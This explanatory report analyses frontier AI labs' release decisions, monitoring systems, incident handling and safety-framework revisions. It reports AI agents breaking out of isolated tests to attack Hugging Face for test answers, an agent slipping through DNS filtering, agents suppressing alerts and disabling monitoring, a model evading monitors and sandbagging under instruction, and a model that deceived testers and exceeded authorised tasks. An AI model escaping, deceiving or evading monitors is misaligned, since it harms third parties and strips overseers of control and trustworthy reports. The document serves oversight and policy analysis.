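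The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models in its ordinary reviews, where these conditions don't apply. Google treats competitors' models as one factor in its residual risk assessment and doesn't promise to announce when they have changed a decision. It can also accept weaker security for its model weights if similar models are no better protected.

The argument for these clauses is strongest when a safeguard does significant harm. A hospital's security team may need a model's help to find flaws in the hospital's network. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, refusing the hospital makes it less safe and does little to hinder the criminals.

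One objection is that small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose one public model enables 100 successful attacks a year, and each later model adds 5 because some criminals find it cheaper or easier to use. After ten more releases there are 150 attacks a year, though no single release decision seemed important. OpenAI avoids this problem when measuring dangerous abilities by using the tools of 2021 as a fixed baseline, but its marginal-risk clause reintroduces the problem when the company chooses safeguards.

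Marginal-risk reasoning also depends on the other model remaining available. If its developer withdraws it or improves its safeguards, the later release may become the easiest model to misuse.

OpenAI's requirement to stay ahead of the other company prevents two developers from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it still allows a large drop in protection. If OpenAI blocked 99% of attacks and a rival blocked 90%, OpenAI could fall to 91% and still be ahead, but it would miss nine times as many attacks. The condition about overall risk therefore matters more. Public announcements matter too, because outsiders can't challenge a comparison they don't know about. Google should make the same promise.

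### GPT-6 Astra: released with restrictions

OpenAI had only a few days of test results when it announced on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It isolated its test environments, restricted network access, strengthened encryption of the model's weights, and monitored everything Astra did as an agent, including during training.

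By September 1, OpenAI had stronger evidence:

- **Known flaws:** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks.
- **Recent flaws:** because Astra might have seen the ExploitBench answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far less text to do it. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
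- **Expert tests:** Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. In a well-protected operating system, it found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control.

OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, which refers to "many" well-protected critical systems. The published examples involve only a few, so OpenAI had to infer that Astra could do the same to others. This inference seems sensible because browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully defended software.

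OpenAI released Astra on September 3 under several conditions. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber abilities. Approved defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. Monitors check its reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. If they detect a possible unauthorised action, they stop the task or, in ChatGPT, may ask the user to review it. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

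The evidence about Astra's own behaviour is mixed. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added to Astra's system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

The UK's AISI found a very different pattern before the release. In its simulations, Astra completed an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The two results are compatible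 because the tests gave the model different opportunities to misbehave. But AISI's result makes it hard to rely on Astra's alignment as the main protection.

That leaves more for the monitors to catch, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. OpenAI notes that Astra was following instructions in these tests and that it breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall. Even so, the results are an example of how two layers of safeguards might fail together.

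OpenAI published less than its own framework required. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. After its two-week training pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. *Path to Astra* describes many new safeguards but no general standard for Critical models, so outsiders can't check what OpenAI did against a rule written in advance.

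Access restrictions are the most convincing part of OpenAI's case because they don't depend on Astra behaving well. They protect much less against Astra acting on its own during an ordinary task.

### GPT-6 Cyber: fewer refusals, stricter access

OpenAI's next Critical release relied even more on access controls. On November 5, it gave selected customers in Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised attack work, access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA reported that OpenAI would extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks.

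Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026) reports that OpenAI verifies customers' identities and eligibility as a condition of using the model. Customers must also accept limits on what they can do with it and who else can use it, use two-factor authentication, and connect from approved internet addresses.

One test shows how much protection depends on the access rules. On a set of known flaws in common business software, Astra with its defensive filters refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% and failed one. That implies about 20 tasks, so Astra's refusals are consistent with it helping on up to about 14% of similar requests.

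Without its usual safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided attacking systems outside its assignment in 99.93% of test cases, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI remains concerned that models may recognise such tests and change their behaviour, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks testers had authorised, without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

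Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also become less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult. If an agent repairing a website needs a password it doesn't have, a lazy one will stop, while a persistent one might search the user's email for it. The user would probably want the agent to ask first, but training that rewards finished work can encourage it to search without asking.

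OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. On November 18, OpenAI still listed GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back.

This decision depended on what the model tended to do, not on a new level of ability. It is good evidence that OpenAI will delay a commercially important model because of alignment tests. But the press accounts give no scores or pass marks, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of what OpenAI required for release.

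### Reaching one threshold but not the next

Many decisions concern a model that has reached one threshold but not the next. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. Opus 5.5 therefore needed safeguards to stop amateurs from using it to make known weapons, but Anthropic could still argue that the model could not replace a leading weapons scientist.

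OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about Astra, rating it High but not Critical for biological and chemical weapons, and published the test results. Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of the four tests for High, but one of these passes depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. Counting refusals this way is right for a safety test, because the model may be able to answer questions it refuses.

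Astra did not reach the indicative threshold on any of the four current tests for Critical. In one, it had to predict how small changes to a protein would affect its function. Astra scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60.

These results are weaker evidence than the ones for High. The tests substitute safer tasks for designing a dangerous pathogen, and OpenAI set several of the thresholds provisionally with advice from 14 outside experts. It also retired an earlier test after some versions of the model inferred from a variable name that each question had only one right answer. A developer that relies on a model being below a threshold needs to retest it as the tests improve.

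### Recording the decision

A release decision depends on facts that can change, so the record should include the evidence, the assumptions behind it, and the changes that would require a new decision. The table applies this to Astra using real evidence, but the conditions in the last column are suggestions.

| Assumption | Evidence | The decision lapses if |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers rarely get past the refusals | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests | A new jailbreak works reliably and OpenAI can't fix it within a week |
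| Astra stays within its assignment | No violations in OpenAI's simulated hacking test, but attacks in 29.2% of AISI's runs without safeguards | Astra takes a serious unauthorised action in real use |
| Monitors can detect bad behaviour | Astra evaded them in some tests when told to | An update makes its reasoning less informative |
| Only trusted people have the advanced cyber features | A small group of testers had access at first | OpenAI opens the features to a new group |
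| The tests found most of Astra's abilities | OpenAI tried several ways of bringing them out | Better software appears, or OpenAI adds a tool or long-term memory |

Specific conditions for revisiting a release are useful because the people who approved it may be reluctant to reopen their decision. A one-week limit on fixing a jailbreak gives them less room to explain away new problems than a promise to "monitor the situation".

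After release, Google submits important changes to a safety case for further review. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working. Neither framework gives release decisions an expiry date. A six-month limit, for example, would force a new review even if nobody had noticed a problem.

The record should also name the person who accepted the remaining risk and include any reviewers' objections. OpenAI already documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and OpenAI employees can ask for a summary. The chief executive can overrule the group, so the record should explain why whenever that happens.

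## Monitoring models in use and learning from incidents

Tests before release cover only a small sample of what people will later do with a model. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 test conversations, and a certain harm occurs about once in every million conversations. The tests would have about a 10% chance of producing the harm at least once, while a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce it about 100 times a day.

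A model may also behave differently in real use than in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they are being tested or graded. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised OpenAI because the usual worry is that models behave better when they notice a test. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The tests were therefore useful for ranking models but predicted poorly how often each one would misbehave.

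### Where the signals come from

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that scan use | Known kinds of misuse, soon after they happen | Harms they weren't trained to recognise |
| Grouped analysis of conversations | New uses and gradual trends | Rare harms |
| Threat-intelligence investigations | Organised attackers who use many accounts | Harm that involves no attacker |
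| User complaints | Harms that people notice | Manipulation that feels like a change of mind |
| Bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws | Ways round a particular safeguard | Problems outside the programme's rules |
| Outside researchers | Problems the developer overlooked or kept quiet about | Anything visible only in private data |

Threat-intelligence analysts start with a suspicious account and look for others that share its payment details, working hours or targets. Developers publish some of these findings so that other companies can look for the same people. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had posed as a security firm and split their attacks into harmless-looking tasks for its model Claude.

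Outside researchers matter because companies don't always report incidents unprompted. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, AI companies often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

### From a signal to a changed test

Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, when someone reports a possible incident, staff decide whether it is an incident and how serious it is, contain it, look for the root cause, and work on longer-term fixes. OpenAI says it "may" also hold a retrospective to record the lessons.

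That last step shouldn't be optional for a serious incident, because fixing the immediate fault can leave the assessment unchanged. Imagine that a bounty hunter gets forbidden laboratory advice by photographing a handwritten question. The developer could respond in three ways:

- **Change the safeguard:** make the filter read handwriting.
- **Change the test:** add handwritten questions to the tests for every later model, and keep some of them away from the team that builds the filter.
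- **Change the threat model:** if beginners are now getting past a step that used to stop them, stop treating that step as a barrier.

A busy team could easily make only the first change and close the case. The next model might then fail in the same way when shown a photographed whiteboard.

OpenAI often turns a failure it has found into a fixed test for later models. In July 2026, its agents carried out unauthorised requests from other agents, and its tests for GPT-6.2 check for this behaviour.

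### Rare events and false alarms

Monitoring for rare harms produces a great many false alarms. Suppose one conversation in a million is harmful, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. For each real case, it raises:

999,999 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alerts

A person who spent five minutes on each alert would need more than 800 hours to find one harmful conversation. Developers therefore review alerts in several stages, starting with the checks that use the fewest resources and saving the more demanding ones for whatever remains. If a second stage wrongly passes on 1% of 10,000 false alerts, 100 are left, and a third stage with the same error rate leaves one.

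Like layers of safeguards, the stages add little if they all rely on the same evidence. Each stage also misses some harmful conversations, so three stages that each catch 90% of those reaching them will together catch only 73%. As with capability tests, the first stage should favour recall over precision.

OpenAI described a system of this kind on October 29, 2026. It looks for misbehaviour by the model, such as deception or unauthorised access, and has four stages, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI*:

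1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity.
2. A second model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reads the full history and can run code to check what happened.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI also sends the second stage a random 5% of the activity that the first stage didn't flag. This lets OpenAI estimate how much the first stage misses, although the sample may miss very rare problems. If the first stage missed 20 incidents, the sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one. The most advanced training runs skip the first stage, so the second stage reviews all of their activity.

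### The Hugging Face incident

In the hacking tests that OpenAI ran in July 2026, the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they got online, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.

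OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never planned to release. A rule that covers only public releases would therefore not have applied to that model.

The design of the test also contributed. The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have had no solution. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't find a legitimate answer kept trying riskier methods. Testers need hard tasks to find the limits of a model's ability, so they can't remove every unsolved one. But they can limit how long an agent keeps trying and give it credit for reporting that it is stuck.

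The message board would also have made the results hard to interpret. Testers usually treat a hundred runs as a hundred independent attempts, but these agents were pooling their work. A success might usefully show what hundreds of agents could do together, but it wouldn't show what one could do alone.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem:

| Date | What staff could see | What followed |
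|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July 5 response didn't know about the board or its significance |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert | OpenAI failed to act on this and other warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) |
| July 4–5 | Heavy use by agents crashed an internal service | The security team repaired the service and testing resumed |
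| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The repair in early July happened to erase the message board, but by July 8 the agents had built another. The security team had treated the crash mainly as a fault in one service, but it was more important that the models were looking for ways out. Someone who knew about both the crash and the May observations would have had a good reason to stop the tests.

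California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The missed warnings show that OpenAI could have foreseen another escape, but not necessarily an attack on this scale. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

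### What OpenAI changed

The main change OpenAI described in November is that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It runs them inside virtual machines and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. During training, when OpenAI is less certain how a model will behave, it relies mainly on this isolation and on monitoring. Once staff start using the model for practical work, the model needs more access, so alignment and limits on what it can do become more important. OpenAI monitors every internal use that involves tools.

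Rules OpenAI announced in August also set time limits for responding to alerts. Monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). Pausing by default is sensible because a needless pause usually does much less harm than an escape.

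A real escape tested the new arrangements on September 20. An agent in training found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). That seems about two hours longer than the August rule allowed.

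The written safety case for the run had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet, and that monitors would detect it if it did. The isolation failed, but the monitors detected the model's access and so provided real protection. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days (IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

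OpenAI can now also stop a model faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and also if the system itself fails. But much of the delay in September came before anyone had clearly decided to stop the run, so the system is most useful when the person on duty has the authority to use it without calling a meeting.

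### The replay

OpenAI also ran its new monitors on the recorded activity from July. According to OpenAI, they would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even if staff had taken three hours to respond, they would have had more than a day left before the breach.

OpenAI ran this replay itself, already knowing what the agents had done, and Diario TI notes that the company has published no independent validation. For its August investigation, OpenAI had improved a monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident, and the newer system may have benefited from that work. The replay is good evidence that OpenAI could catch a very similar incident, but weaker evidence that it could catch an unfamiliar one.

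The claim also leaves out false alarms. A monitor that raised an alert every ten minutes would have passed this test, but its users would soon have learned to ignore it. The test also used recorded agents, which can't react to being watched. Associated Press reports that, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

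A better test would mix several new kinds of simulated escape into weeks of ordinary activity. People who hadn't built the monitors would design the escapes, then count how many the monitors detected, how many false alerts they raised, and how long staff took to act. The September incident is more convincing than the replay because nobody had planned it, but it is only one case.

### Reporting duties and deadlines

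| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers report to | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state |
| Main deadlines | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
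| Urgent cases | Covered by the shorter deadlines | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline listed here |
| Status | Applies to companies that signed the Code | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

OpenAI identified its agents' involvement in the Hugging Face attack on July 20 and announced it on July 21. If each deadline had run from July 20, and the incident had qualified under all three sets of rules, a report would have been due by July 23 in New York, July 25 in the EU and August 4 in California. But if the deadlines had run from late May, when one of OpenAI's teams saw agents reaching the internet, all three would have passed before the attack began. A developer can therefore have longer to report if the staff who notice a problem don't recognise it as an incident.

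California's law may not cover the attack, because most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply, but someone would still have to show both the deception and the greater risk. The EU Code fits better because it lists cybersecurity breaches. Even so, a near miss could fall outside both sets of rules, although other developers could learn a lot from it.

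The public can't easily tell what companies have reported. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and its emergency office doesn't have to start publishing anonymised summaries until 2027. The EU Code doesn't require companies to publish their incident reports, and New York's reporting duty hasn't begun. Most of what outsiders know about the July attack comes from the companies' announcements and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days for that investigation (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

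Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. The figure is hard to interpret without details, because a brief escape that harmed nobody and the theft of medical records would each count as one incident. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, his complaint says OpenAI answered state subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims. On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". The framework could cover near misses that the laws leave out, but OpenAI decides what to disclose.

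### The cost to privacy

Monitoring AI agents in a company's own laboratory raises few privacy problems. Monitoring the public's use of chatbots raises more, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a mistaken alert can lead a stranger to read those conversations.

Staged review reduces this drawback as well as the workload. In the earlier example, staff who checked every alert from the first detector would read about 10,000 innocent conversations for each harmful one. With three stages, they would read about one innocent conversation for each harmful one. Software would still scan all one million conversations, though, and some people will speak less freely if they know that.

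Developers can also study conversations in groups. A model summarises each conversation without identifying details, software sorts the summaries by subject, and staff see only the groups above a minimum size. Anthropic's Clio system works this way. The minimum size protects individuals but hides rare harms. For example, a minimum of 1,000 conversations would hide a new scam that appears in 300.

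The choice is harder when a model remembers past conversations, because a monitor has to read that history to interpret some messages. "I've sorted everything out now", for example, may be harmless or worrying, depending on what the user wrote over the previous six weeks. The history reveals far more than a single conversation would, and if the user has connected an email account, it may include private information about friends who have never used the product.

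As a compromise, developers could keep a short safety note instead of the full history, much as OpenAI does with its safety summaries. But a note that someone may be suicidal is very sensitive, and a mistaken one could affect how the model treats that person for months. Such notes should expire unless new evidence supports them, and only systems that protect the user should be able to read them.

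Developers can sometimes monitor agents by checking their actions instead of reading everything. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before its always-on agents act, along with controls over users' information. To stop an agent from sending a private document to the wrong person, a checker needs to see the document and the recipient, but not the rest of the inbox. Checking actions doesn't help with emotional reliance, where the harm may come entirely from conversation.

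Developers also have to decide when to report users to outsiders. In August 2025, OpenAI said that its reviewers could refer imminent threats against other people to the police, but that it wasn't referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Lawsuits may push companies to intervene more often. Reuters reports more than 30 suits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. If companies respond by reporting every doubtful case, most of the people the police visit will have done nothing wrong, because real threats are rare.

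## Revising risk categories as capabilities change

Incidents and test results can show a developer that its list of risks is incomplete or that a threshold is in the wrong place. Developers then have to revise their frameworks, since nobody in 2023 could foresee everything models would do by 2026. But a company that changes a threshold also wants to release its next model, so the change may reflect new evidence, commercial interests, or both.

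### How a framework changes

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for periodic updates as a common element of these policies. OpenAI called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) a "living document". Under the current version, the company reviews its Tracked Categories periodically and whenever it learns something significant. Its Safety Advisory Group also looks at new research on each Research Category and decides whether to recommend a change. For autonomous replication, the framework lists the likely change as making it a Tracked Category, but doesn't specify what finding would trigger this.

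The Frontier Governance Framework has firmer rules, because OpenAI wrote it to satisfy California and the EU:

1. The Safety Advisory Group or a senior manager, such as the head of Preparedness or the general counsel, proposes a change.
2. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary.
3. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight".
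4. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

OpenAI must also assess the whole document at least once every 12 months, but models change faster than that. OpenAI first treated a released model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026 and placed Astra at Critical on September 1. A company that reviewed its framework only in January would have had no review between those dates, so reviews triggered by events matter more than scheduled ones. OpenAI's list of reasons to update includes new capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry.

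Revising risk categories also depends on who is available to do the work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

Anthropic keeps a public log of its revisions and links several of them to a redline, a copy with the changes marked. It lists no redline for version 3.0, its largest revision, but that version was a complete rewrite, so marking every change might not have helped readers much.

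### Revisions since 2023

| Date | Document | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | First policy, with safeguards tied to AI Safety Levels (ASLs) | To manage risks in a fast-moving field |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta) | First framework; tracked cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy | To prepare for catastrophic risks from more powerful models |
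| May 2024 | Google, version 1 | First thresholds, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research | To identify dangerous abilities in advance |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Tests every six months instead of three; informal estimates replaced a sixfold buffer | To avoid rushed tests; no reliable way to calculate the buffer |
| February 2025 | Google, version 2 | Added exploratory thresholds for deceptive reasoning | A model might undermine human control |
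| March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 protection |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Dropped persuasion; split model autonomy into three; moved nuclear and radiological risks to research; removed the Low and Medium levels | To focus on risks that meet five criteria |
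| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Reduced the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop | The log calls the change minor and gives no reason |
| September 2025 | Google, version 3 | Added harmful manipulation; extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments | Research on manipulation; risks from misaligned models |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Replaced unilateral ASL commitments with industry recommendations, roadmaps and Risk Reports | One company's restraint achieves little if others continue |
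| April 2, 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.1 | Defined a doubling of AI progress more exactly | Readers found the wording unclear |
| April 17, 2026 | Google, version 3.1 | Added Tracked Capability Levels | To notice less extreme risks sooner |
| April 29, 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.2 | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over reviews | None in the log |
| May 26, 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.3 | Reworded the threshold for novel weapons | To match the threat of concern better |
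| May 28, 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | New document that includes harmful manipulation and loss of control | To meet legal requirements |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Announced a rewrite | Models are reaching the highest thresholds |

Anthropic revised its test for automated research again in version 3.4, in July 2026, the fifth revision in under five months. Frequent changes make models harder to compare. Anthropic said in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold, and in September that Claude Opus 5.5 had not crossed one, but it used a different policy each time.

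Splitting a risk category can also change what a framework requires. OpenAI separated self-improvement from the rest of "model autonomy" because it posed a distinct risk of rapid, hard-to-track acceleration and needed different tests. That seems sensible, but the other two parts, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, became Research Categories and lost their thresholds.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls version 2 clearly better than the first, partly because it deals with misaligned models used inside the company. The reviewer also thinks version 2 "isn't much of a commitment", since it doesn't say how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Both points look stronger since the Hugging Face breach, which began with models OpenAI was using internally.

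### Persuasion

In 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside weapons and hacking. A model would rate Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI's rules at the time also barred it from releasing a model that still rated High in any category after safeguards were applied.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It explained that the framework covers a specific kind of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). Goldman and Kahn (2025) wrote in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The headline is accurate for the framework, but OpenAI said it would still handle persuasion through its other policies.

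Five months later, Google did the opposite and added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. Flynn and colleagues presented the addition as putting Google's research on manipulation into practice. Google also had no criterion about speed or irreversibility that would have ruled it out.

OpenAI listed harmful manipulation as a risk category again in May 2026, in its Frontier Governance Framework, because the EU Code requires providers to cover it. Nothing in the document suggests that OpenAI had changed its mind about the category. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories but is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess this one, and has not yet published a threshold for it.

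There are good arguments for OpenAI's 2025 decision to stop tracking persuasion as a risk category. A threshold is hard to define because much ordinary writing, from charity appeals to job applications, is persuasive. Tests of a model also can't measure how many people its messages will reach. And OpenAI had not reported that any model was at the High level for persuasion, so the category took up attention without stopping any release.

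In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Thezvi calls OpenAI's reasoning about persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society as a whole, but he does not accept that society could cope with a model at the old Critical level, even with warning. He argues that such a framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. He also reports a response from OpenAI's o3 model that called the company's argument coherent but unconvincing and recommended making persuasion at least a Research Category. The recommendation is a good one, although a chatbot's response is weak evidence for it.

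OpenAI had reasonable grounds for removing persuasion from its main list of risk categories, but much weaker grounds for leaving it out of the Research Categories, which it created in the same document. Persuasion fits the purpose of those categories well, and including it would have required further work on threats and tests but no thresholds.

Later evidence supports this view. By 2026, experiments had found AI more persuasive than elite debaters in text conversations. This is far short of convincing almost anyone to act against their own interests, but a Research Category is meant to track this kind of progress.

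OpenAI also published its five criteria in the same version that dropped persuasion. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether persuasion failed criteria that OpenAI had already written, or whether OpenAI wrote the criteria to justify dropping it. OpenAI could have removed this doubt by publishing the criteria a few months before applying them.

### Google's lower thresholds

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A year later, Google took the opposite approach to the same problem and added a lower level.

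OpenAI wanted every level to require specific action. A Medium rating didn't stop a release, so people could easily argue about it even though the answer didn't affect any decision. But when a model moved from Low to Medium, the public could see that it had become more dangerous. Now that only High and Critical remain, a model far below High gets the same result as one just below it, and readers have to compare test scores to tell them apart.

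Google's Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) restore some of that warning. Google kept its critical capability levels (CCLs) when it added the TCLs, but it had "sharpened" the CCL definitions the previous September to pick out the threats that need the strictest protection. If that moved any threats out of the CCLs, some of what the TCLs now cover may once have belonged to the higher level, and adding them would be less of a tightening than it looks. Google doesn't say in its announcement whether this happened. It could clarify this with a short table showing where each old threat now belongs.

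### Anthropic's rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required any model that crossed a capability threshold to have a matching set of safeguards, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level. For example, if a model had crossed one of the thresholds for AI research, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

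Version 3.0 replaced this system with the industry-wide recommendations, the Risk Reports, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps that set out Anthropic's own goals. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

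Anthropic had a technical reason to change as well as a competitive one. Two weeks earlier, it had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI research threshold. A rule that requires a yes or no answer works badly when the best answer is "probably not". A Risk Report can describe that uncertainty, and it covers models whether or not they have crossed the threshold.

The timing is also the main reason for suspicion, because Anthropic removed the automatic consequences of crossing a threshold just as it was becoming hard to show that its models hadn't crossed one. The new system could have kept some of those consequences, for instance by requiring stronger safeguards whenever Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

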